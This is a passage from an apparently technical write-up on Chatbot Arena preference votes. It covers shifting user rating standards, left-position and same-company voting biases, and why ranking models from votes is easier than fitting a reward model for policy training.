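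The rise also appeared among returning voters, although Chen and colleagues identified them by network address, which several people can share. It remained after controlling for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts. The most likely explanation is that better models raised people's expectations. If so, a thumbs-down meant something slightly different in 2024 than in 2023, while a choice between two answers kept its meaning. This is stronger evidence for comparisons than most of the small studies of labelling formats, because it comes from many real users over more than a year. Old absolute ratings can still be useful if they are adjusted for changing standards. Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly change in standards from votes on other unchanged models, and adjusting for it cut the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

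In 2026, Arena began asking users to compare two answers partway through some ordinary chats, and found that voters favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena now estimates both biases together with the models' scores and removes them. A developer who fits a reward model to such votes would need a similar correction.

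### Ranking models and scoring responses

Arena's task is much easier than fitting a reward model. Ranking 427 models requires estimating 426 independent score differences, and each model has taken part in about 43,000 contests on average. Because the same models are compared repeatedly, Arena can estimate each score's uncertainty from its own records. A policy's responses are mostly new, and nearly all of them have no votes, so a reward model must score them by their resemblance to labelled responses. Any estimate of the reward model's uncertainty relies on the same resemblance. A selection rule for a reward model therefore depends on an uncertainty estimate that may be wrong, while one for ranking models can rely mainly on counting.

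Votes on a model with fixed weights remain relevant as they accumulate, whereas comparisons of a policy's responses lose value as training changes the policy. Uneven selection is also easier to correct in a ranking. As long as every pair of models has some chance of being compared, reweighting can correct for differences in how often each pair appears. In training data, if a selection rule never shows labellers a certain kind of response, reweighting the other labels cannot replace the missing ones.

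The ranking is easier partly because it requires less detailed information. A score measures a model's average performance over everything visitors ask. It doesn't show which of two answers to a particular prompt is better, and improving a policy requires that information.

Averaging also lets Arena's own reward model rank new models well, because its mistakes on individual answers largely cancel out over many prompts. Arena trained it on votes up to the end of April 2026 and tested it on models released later. The correlation between its ranking and the live ranking was above 0.98. For pairs of models more than 10 points apart, it picked the better one over 90% of the time, although a 10-point lead means winning only 51.4% of votes. Training a policy to maximise the reward model's scores, however, would amplify its mistakes.
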